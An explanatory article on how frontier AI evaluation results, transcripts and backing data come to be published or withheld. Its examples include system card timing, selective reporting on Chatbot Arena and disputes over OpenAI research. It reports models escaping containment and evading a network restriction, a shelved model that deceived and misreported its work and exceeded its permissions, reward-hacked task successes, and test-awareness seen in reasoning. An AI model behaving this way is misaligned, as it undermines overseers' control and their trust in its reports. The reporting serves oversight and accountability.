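# How results of frontier AI evaluations, and the data behind them, come to be published or withheld

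## What does a model evaluation produce, and who controls each part?

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) evaluate them before and after release. Outside organisations and government institutes also run evaluations. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, and whether to buy or regulate it.

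Most readers see an evaluation as a single number, such as a percentage on a named test. That number comes from a large body of material (questions, answers, software, and records of everything the model did), and usually no one organisation controls all of it. Whether the number is published, and whether anybody can check it, depends on who holds which part of the material and what the holders have promised each other.

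### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a newly trained model in six weeks and asks an outside evaluator to test how well it can break into computer systems. A test done before the public gets the model is called a pre-deployment evaluation. This example is invented, but its technical details come from a real run of the same size, described in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

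The evaluator first picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models on it. This one has 40 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, in which the contestant has to find a secret line of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak computer system. The field uses these terms loosely. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, calls the task set itself an "evaluation" and notes that others would call it a benchmark.

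The puzzles come with an answer key, here the 40 flags, so a simple program can mark each attempt right or wrong. Many tests have no such key. If a question has many acceptable answers, a grader, often another language model, scores them using a rubric, which lists the scoring levels and the criteria for each. NAAIMES recommends checking model graders against human graders on a sample, and keeping the records of both the grader model and the model under test.

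The evaluator then connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. (Some researchers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing.) Dubois and colleagues used a harness that let the model run code, see the result and try again, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A score from such a test depends on the harness and the token budget as well as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget.

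The model attempts each puzzle ten times, which makes 400 runs. Every run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it issued and the computer's replies, usually with times, token counts and error codes. Many current models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they act or answer. Developers often keep this text private. Reviewers want it because monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports.

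A case in the OpenAI playbook shows what reasoning text can add. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model had reason to think that a high score might block its release. A model trying to protect its release might have answered badly on purpose, but GPT-5.5 answered correctly. However, in 52% of those runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model took the situation for a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in comparison runs. Someone with only the answers would have seen the reassuring result but not these signs.

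Marking the 400 runs gives the item-level results, which are the outcomes on each task. If the model found the flag every time on 20 puzzles, eight times out of ten on four more, and never on the other 16, it succeeded in 232 of 400 runs, an average score of 58%. A second model could get the same average by finding each of the 40 flags a little more than half the time. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker who can try again, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell the two models apart.

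The average is also uncertain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval), so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

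The last product of an evaluation is the written conclusion. Our evaluator might write that the model can carry out routine intrusions unaided but falls short of an experienced professional. Such conclusions depend on judgements made while reading transcripts. When Dubois and colleagues got an unexpectedly low score from their own hacking test, they read a selection of transcripts and found the model declining key steps as "too dangerous", so part of the low score reflected refusal rather than inability. Scores can also be too high. METR, another outside evaluator, measures the length of task a model can complete by the time a human would need for it. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

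Much of this material ends up in one computer file. *Log Files*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists the contents: the task, the model and its settings, the aggregate results, and each sample's input, output, target answer and score. Because files can run to several gigabytes, the software lets users open the header alone, which contains the settings and aggregate scores. It is therefore technically easy to share a score without anything else. Anyone who receives the full file also receives the questions and the answer key.

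Backing data is everything a reader would need to check a published result, including the tasks, item-level results, transcripts and code. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the exact model version, code version and settings, because the logs may be unreadable later without them. An evaluator who keeps every file may still have no right to share any of them.

### The four parties

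The developer trains the model and, until release, decides who may use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards, and giving several organisations direct access to the chain of thought. Developers also run many tests themselves and publish a selection of the results in a system card, their own report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release.

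An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. METR and Apollo Research come up most often. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

The benchmark owner wrote the tasks or paid for them, and is often yet another organisation. SecureBio, for example, has a test of practical virology knowledge that is among the outside evaluations of OpenAI's models. University groups and developers can also own benchmarks.

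Government institutes can test models themselves, write guidance or build software. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network behind the NAAIMES guidance, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In the invented test, the institute has asked to see the findings before release, and the developer has agreed.

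Real arrangements mix these roles. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes a deal in which the US AI Safety Institute helps create benchmarks, Scale (a private company) runs the tests, and the developer chooses whether to share its results with the institute. The US standards agency NIST has since started its own programme, which, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance.

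### Ownership, access, licence and confidentiality

When people say a company "has" the data from a test, they can mean any of four things, and many disputes over publication come from confusing them.

The owner of material holds legal title to it and may use it, share it or withhold it unless a law or promise prevents that. Ownership of the text a model writes depends largely on the contract. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, an ordinary customer owns all the output it receives, while the company's terms for outside testers treat the output of an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A contract can also restrict what owners do with their output. OpenAI's *Business terms*, for example, generally forbid customers to use theirs to develop competing models.

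Access means being able to see the material or work with it, whatever one's rights to it. Developers tend to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

A licence is the owner's permission to do certain things and not others. An evaluator may have a licence to run a benchmark on a model but not to reprint the questions.

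Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information. It binds a person or organisation that has promised to keep the information secret, which can be someone with access, a licensee, or even the owner.

In the invented test, different parties hold these four powers. The benchmark owner owns the 40 puzzles and the flags. The evaluator has a licence to run them and has promised not to pass them on. The developer should not see them, since it could train its next model on them. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so every puzzle passes through the developer's systems. The developer may therefore have access to the benchmark without owning any of it, unless it agrees not to store what comes in. OpenAI says it has provided testers with this kind of arrangement, "zero-data retention", where needed.

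Control of the transcripts is harder to assign. Suppose the contract gives the developer ownership of whatever its unreleased model writes. The evaluator has copies on its own machines and a licence to study them. But each transcript opens with a puzzle that belongs to the benchmark owner, and each successful one contains the flag. Publishing the transcripts in full therefore requires consent from both the developer and the benchmark owner.

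The evaluator calculated the 58% score and wrote the conclusion, and in this example it owns the text of its report. However, it has agreed to send the developer anything it writes about the unreleased model and to publish only with the developer's consent. This contractual power to review a text and refuse consent is called an approval right. The developer can publish the 58% in its system card on release day, even though it did none of the evaluation work. The government institute has read the whole report but received it in confidence, so under this arrangement it cannot publish the score.

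### The usual reasons for withholding

Parties that withhold material usually do so for one or more of four reasons, two of which come from the Canadian post. ISED takes maximum transparency as the default, with two exceptions. The first is material that could help someone do harm, such as question-and-answer pairs about weapons or working methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The second is test sets that would lose their value if published. A model that has seen the test during training gets an inflated score, a problem called contamination. A common defence is a held-out set of tasks or answers, which the owner keeps from developers so that somebody can check a score independently.

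Trade secrets are mainly the developers' concern. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it may be impossible to replicate a developer's tests exactly if doing so requires sensitive company property, or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share.

Reputation is a motive that outsiders attribute, and neither ISED nor the Forum gives it as a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, came close to suggesting it in a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She argued that when companies write their own tests and grade themselves, the evaluations can be biased and less information gets shared.

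| Reason | What the party fears | Parts it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses the material to cause harm | Task set, answer key, transcripts, chain of thought, harness |
| Contamination | Later models train on the test and score too high | Task set, answer key, any transcript that repeats them |
| Trade secrets | Competitors learn how a model works or what is coming | Chain of thought, transcripts, harness, scores of an unreleased model |
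| Reputation | The developer, evaluator or benchmark owner looks bad | Average score, item-level results, transcripts, written conclusion |

Information withheld from the public can still be shared with others. ISED distinguishes the general public from trusted bodies such as governments, which may receive sensitive detail under controls, and from the developer, which may need a full account of a weakness to fix it.

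The reasons for withholding overlap most on transcripts. One successful run from the invented test contains a working intrusion, a copy of the puzzle, reasoning text that the developer keeps private and possibly something embarrassing, so an outsider who learns only that the transcripts are private cannot tell which reason applies. It is harder to justify withholding the average score alone, because nobody can use "58%" to train a model or break into a computer. Before release, however, a developer could still object that competitors would learn from it how strong the next product will be.

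## When do developers publish results on their own models?

Developers of frontier models usually publish their own test results in a system card on the day they release the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) called such reports "fairly standard" for AI labs. Some statutes now set deadlines, but otherwise the practice rests on habit and on two promises the companies made, in 2023 and 2024, that didn't specify a publication date.

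In 2019 a group of researchers, several of them at Google, proposed that a trained model should come with a "model card", a page or two on what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer account of its safety testing and called it a system card. That July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish a report on every significant new public release, with the safety evaluations they had carried out. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

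The next year, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes two passages from the text. The companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to be open with the public about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where the added danger or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society. Details they could not publish should still go to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

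Under the Seoul commitments, companies are expected to test models well before release, but there is no deadline for publishing anything. Companies are also expected to be open about how they carry out the commitments, which they could plausibly do with a policy document and no results for any particular model. A late model card breaks with custom, but it is arguable whether it also breaks a commitment.

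Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should report safety-critical information to government, the rest of the industry and civil society, because developers have much of the information about the risks of the frontier systems they build and run. They also expect reporting to lead developers to manage risk better. People who disagree about much else support more disclosure. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* lists the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the critic Gary Marcus, and the governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that nobody can regulate deliberately while the public has no idea what companies are building.

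### Late, missing and punctual reports

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. It published no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model".

That explanation fits the White House commitments, which left out models below the frontier, but the developer decides which of its models count as frontier. Anthropic considered GPT-4.1 important enough to include a few weeks later, when it and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* dates the publication of those results to 27 August 2025, 135 days after GPT-4.1 launched.

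Developers released three other products that year before publishing the cards for them. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, came out about three weeks before its card, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For xAI's Grok 4, the gap was about six weeks. Google explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still an "experimental" release. Critics answered that any model the public can use is a public release. Their argument is stronger, because the label describes how finished the company thinks the product is and doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to the risks that a card would have described.

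OpenAI appears to have published results much more promptly for its autumn 2026 releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day the model was released. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is too, judging by the launch date in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Release | OpenAI's account of its tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
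| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card ("not a frontier model") | Never closed by a card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card, 3 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Week of 21 September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card, 22 September | A few days at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Statements to the press, 28 September | No release to count from |
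| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | System card, 17 November | 0 days |

OpenAI also now issues cards for smaller releases than it used to. In 2025 it released a new model family without a card, but on 7 October 2026 it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two existing models.

"Release day" can be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. Most users therefore got the card before the model, which is the better order. When a launch is labelled "experimental", the same ambiguity works against users, who may get the model before the card.

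### What a launch deadline does to a report

Staff at a company about to launch a product will rush any report that must be finished before the launch. The change log in the Astra card gives some idea of the problems this causes.

In July 2026, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, two OpenAI models escaped containment, got onto the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source developers. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. On release day, the company announced that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards.

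Six days later OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. It explained which evaluations it had constructed after training, and how a "honeypot" evaluation (a test that offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave) related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter for a figure like 0%, because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote more about the limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On the same day it removed a chart comparing models on a different measure, "to reduce confusion".

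Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had run the benchmark with the wrong configuration. It also added Astra's results on the new versions of some alignment evaluations that it had updated by then.

OpenAI deserves credit for corrections like these, and a dated log lets readers find them. But the corrections don't appear everywhere the original claims do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the separate summary dated 3 September, claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. The same paragraph in the revised card ends with an additional sentence that refers readers to the limits of the evidence, including those that arise because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

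The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI edited the GPT-6.2 card on launch day, changing a passage on AI self-improvement from (in his paraphrase) "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

### Models at work before release

In January 2025 METR argued that release is the wrong moment to focus on, because a company can use a model for weeks or months before selling it. Crash tests suit cars, which are dangerous mostly after they are sold, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model itself, working as an agent, may pursue unintended goals and sabotage research. If the company is already using the model, testing it only before release comes too late to address these risks.

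METR's examples were hypothetical when it wrote that, but there have now been three real incidents that did not depend on a model being released. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions a second incident, in which an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a third. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

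METR first proposed testing models earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, still recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". OpenAI had such a requirement by September. The Astra card describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before internal use, then a period of restricted deployment before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, with monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

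The developer had changed when it ran the tests, but it still published the report, including its account of the gate, on the day the product went on sale.

Using a model internally before publishing its results is harder to defend with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to help build better AI, and it is the first model the company has released externally to reach that level. OpenAI's own researchers are best placed to use such a capability. According to the card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI worries that a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that such contributions "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm". All these dangers arise inside the company, where staff were already using Astra, but OpenAI published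 the warning when outsiders could buy the model.

A gap measured from the first internal use would therefore be more informative than the gaps in the table, but companies seldom publish that date.

### Two models that the public could not use

Developers kept Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra out of general release in 2026 because of what they found in testing, but the public learned about the two models in very different ways.

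Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so most outsiders could not try it, but the company still published a system card. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on a report by Carlini and colleagues, says Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some runs for under $50.

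OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record. In Rai's account of the report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. Mint adds that it relied on external tools when that was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

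None of those three articles gives a score or identifies the tasks. Readers learn the direction of the results but can't tell whether the model misreported its work in one run out of a hundred or one out of three.

OpenAI has published much more about the same kinds of behaviour in its system cards for models it did release. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, the company reported in its GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. That fault is at least related to the one that helped lead OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1.

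The contrast is partly innocent, because some organisations had access to Mythos Preview and needed to know what they were handling, whereas nobody outside OpenAI needed instructions on GPT-6.1 Astra. It is also more comfortable to announce that your model is too powerful than that it misdescribes its own work, though whether this influenced either company is a guess. Speed was not the obstacle, since OpenAI took no more than five days to report on the agent that escaped its offline training, and that agent also ran on an unreleased internal research model.

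The missing detail would have been useful to other developers. According to Mint, Jain told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Any company training agents for long tasks is likely to face the same trade-off, and Kolt and colleagues want the industry to share findings of this sort.

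Israel National News quotes Jain as also telling CNBC that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", and adding that development has to be safe inside the company too. Staff may still use a model that the company decides not to ship, but a rule that ties reports to releases would not require a report on it.

### Reporting without a release

On 27 June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes on its *Updates* page as its views on "information relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk". Its January post had already argued for including models that the public has never seen. METR wanted companies to publish their policies on whether to scale up, when to disclose dangerous capabilities, and how to limit the risks of development and internal use. It wanted independent experts to scrutinise those measures, and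 much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some assurance that companies were following their own policies. It also argued that if a new model will change society or concentrate power, people have a right to know in time to prepare or object.

METR conceded that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft, since thieves can't target what they don't know about. For that reason, it did not ask for immediate announcements. It compared this to software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw may responsibly delay disclosing it.

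A company that must publish every alarming result has a reason to look less hard for such results, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that found nothing from one that barely looked. This is a more serious objection than the commercial one to reporting on unreleased models, because it involves damage to the testing as well as the reporting. It probably counts against a duty to publish each bad result as it turns up. It counts much less against a duty to describe at regular intervals what the company tested and how, because a company that had stopped looking would have to report that it had done little testing.

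Requiring developers to publish results when they first use a model internally, rather than when they release it publicly, would have its own problems. The date of first internal use is hard to determine because there is no clear line between training and internal use. Developers would be at least as rushed as they are before a public release, and they would resist disclosing unannounced products.

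A fixed reporting schedule avoids most of these problems. If companies reported every quarter, no launch would depend on the report, and shelved models would be covered too. A delay of a few months would protect commercial plans. The drawback is that each report describes slightly old models, so readers have to treat results on the last model as evidence about the next. That is reasonable while progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, but much less so if new models start to be much more capable than their predecessors.

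Some risk reports are only loosely tied to model releases. Anthropic issued risk reports, which are written arguments with evidence about how dangerous its models are, in February and August 2026. METR published a review of part of the first on 8 May, and reviews of two parts of the second on 20 October and 5 November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is further removed from the release cycle. It assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what those companies were launching. All four took part voluntarily, in what METR calls a pilot.

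Developers may share results with governments before they share them with the public. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers voluntarily briefing an agency on a novel capability or on preliminary findings from internal attempts to break a model. These briefings may be informal, and both sides agree on what is useful to share. This fits the Seoul provision on trusted bodies, but it means that nobody else can tell whether a briefing took place.

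### What a transparency grade measures

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year on their safety practices, including how much they disclose. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collects public material, such as model cards and research papers, and surveys the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute publishes the average.

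| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

The ten indicators behind the "Information sharing" grade mostly cover things other than publishing test results. They include whether a company discloses its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it has joined various voluntary schemes, how it reports serious incidents, and how it engages with proposed safety regulation. They also include whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. None is about the timing of system cards.

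Test results fall under risk assessment, where the experts consider how well a company tests its current flagship models. They would probably overlook a shelved model, or one that the developer doesn't count as frontier, like GPT-4.1. Despite its name, the grade also depends on disclosure, because the experts work from published evidence and survey answers. A company that tests carefully but keeps the results to itself may therefore get much the same grade as one that doesn't test.

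The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual grades. The same three companies lead in both domains, and a different choice of weights would not easily close the gap between them and the bottom of the table. The grades are already an outdated guide to recent conduct because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's B- for information sharing therefore predates the Hugging Face breach, the corrections to the Astra card and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

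## Which results are left out, and how does that distort the ones published?

A developer can publish only true scores and still mislead people by choosing which scores they see. This practice, called selective reporting, is harder to notice than a late system card, because readers get a score on time and don't know how many others the developer collected. The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena.

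### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess players. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than one against a weak opponent. On the usual scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time.

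*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some developers test several versions of an unreleased model at once under invented names, see all the scores, and publish only the best. The study covered two million battles between 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers had to count the private variants themselves. From January to March 2025 they collected about 5,800 battles from the site. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

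The figure of 27 is therefore an estimate. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, and a sample of battles can miss variants. The sampling period also happened to cover Meta's launch, which makes Meta look unusual beside companies that launched nothing that spring. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS conference site keeps the number but attributes it to "one provider". LMArena disputed several other figures in its reply to the paper, but not this one.

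The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

### What the best of 27 is worth

Any score based on a sample of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score differs from the true score by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents would give that precision. The developer publishes only the highest score.

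If a developer tests n equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high by an average of σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where σ is the standard error of each score. For 27 draws the expected maximum is 2.0, so with a standard error of 10 points the developer can expect to publish about 1,220 for a model whose true score is 1,200. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half.

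| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. The benefit would be smaller if the variants shared some of their errors, because an error common to all of them doesn't help any one of them win.

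Real variants also differ in quality, which changes the result more. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of 27 will score about two of those standard deviations above the average. Luck accounts for σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead. With τ and σ both at 10 points, the best variant scores 28 points above the average, and 14 of those points are luck. If τ is 20, it scores 45 points above, and only 9 are luck. So when the variants differ more in quality, the top score overstates the best variant's quality less, and the developer has a better model to release.

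Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation but reported its result in two incompatible ways. They write in a summary box that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. Both are far more than the 10 points of luck assumed above, so the simulated gains depend mainly on how much the variants' scores were assumed to vary. Neither figure measures Meta's gain, and calculating that would require the 27 scores.

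The researchers also tried the tactic on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

### LMArena's reply and its later rules

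Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. LMArena was defending its main product.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by publishing the best of several scores. The experiment shows that the tactic can work, although two copies are too few to show how well.

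LMArena's argument about fresh votes is much better. LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that this benefit fades as people keep voting after the release. Its estimate is close to the calculation above, which gives about 14 points for the same case. The fading is also easy to check. If a variant wins with a score that is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, 1,200 fresh votes would cut the expected excess to 10 points, and 10,800 fresh votes would cut it to 2.

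LMArena responded to the criticism about secrecy by saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, so a developer who had read the earlier rules might reasonably not have known this was allowed.

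Fresh votes also can't remove every advantage of private testing. Developers collect prompts from the site's users through each variant they test, and when Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained small models and found that raising Arena data from none of the training mix to 70% increased the win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the Arena. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the live leaderboard. Still, if a developer has tuned a model to the tastes of Arena voters, more votes from the same people will only confirm its high score.

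LMArena first planned to mark a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under LMArena's current rules, last updated in September 2025, any score based on votes from before a release is preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The new rule covers more models but doesn't define "enough". Developers may still test multiple variants, and LMArena gives them the results privately and then removes the models. A reader who sees a preliminary score knows to be careful with it, but can't tell whether it was the best of two variants or the best of 27.

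### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Outsiders could at least estimate how many Chatbot Arena results they weren't seeing. That is much harder with a company's internal research, because a decision to drop a project may leave no public trace.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, economics researcher Tom Cunningham left in September after becoming frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo adds that the company's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, whose job includes lobbying. eWeek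 says OpenAI denied the accusation, but the company statement it quotes contains no direct denial.

Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, recounts a spring 2026 *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun in which unnamed sources said that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had killed or sidelined five projects. They concerned AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap in its use, its influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane explained on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Sun's sources said the company's rule was to release nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

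Only part of this is documented. METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and is now at METR. Lehane's remark about physics is also on the record. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave an earlier account in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also considered some limits reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's.

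Unnamed sources supplied the rest, including the wording of Cunningham's message, the second departure, the five projects and the rule about solutions. The eWeek and Gizmodo articles both rely on *WIRED*, so they aren't independent confirmation. Sun did her own reporting, but her sources may overlap with *WIRED*'s.

OpenAI has since published some unwelcome findings about jobs. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for the company, classified 18% of US jobs as at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% might see employment fall as the work is reorganised, while 12% could grow. In a foreword, OpenAI's chief economist says the company's role is to find where the economy is changing and "disseminate this data widely". In November 2026 the company published *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork that found shifting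 demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

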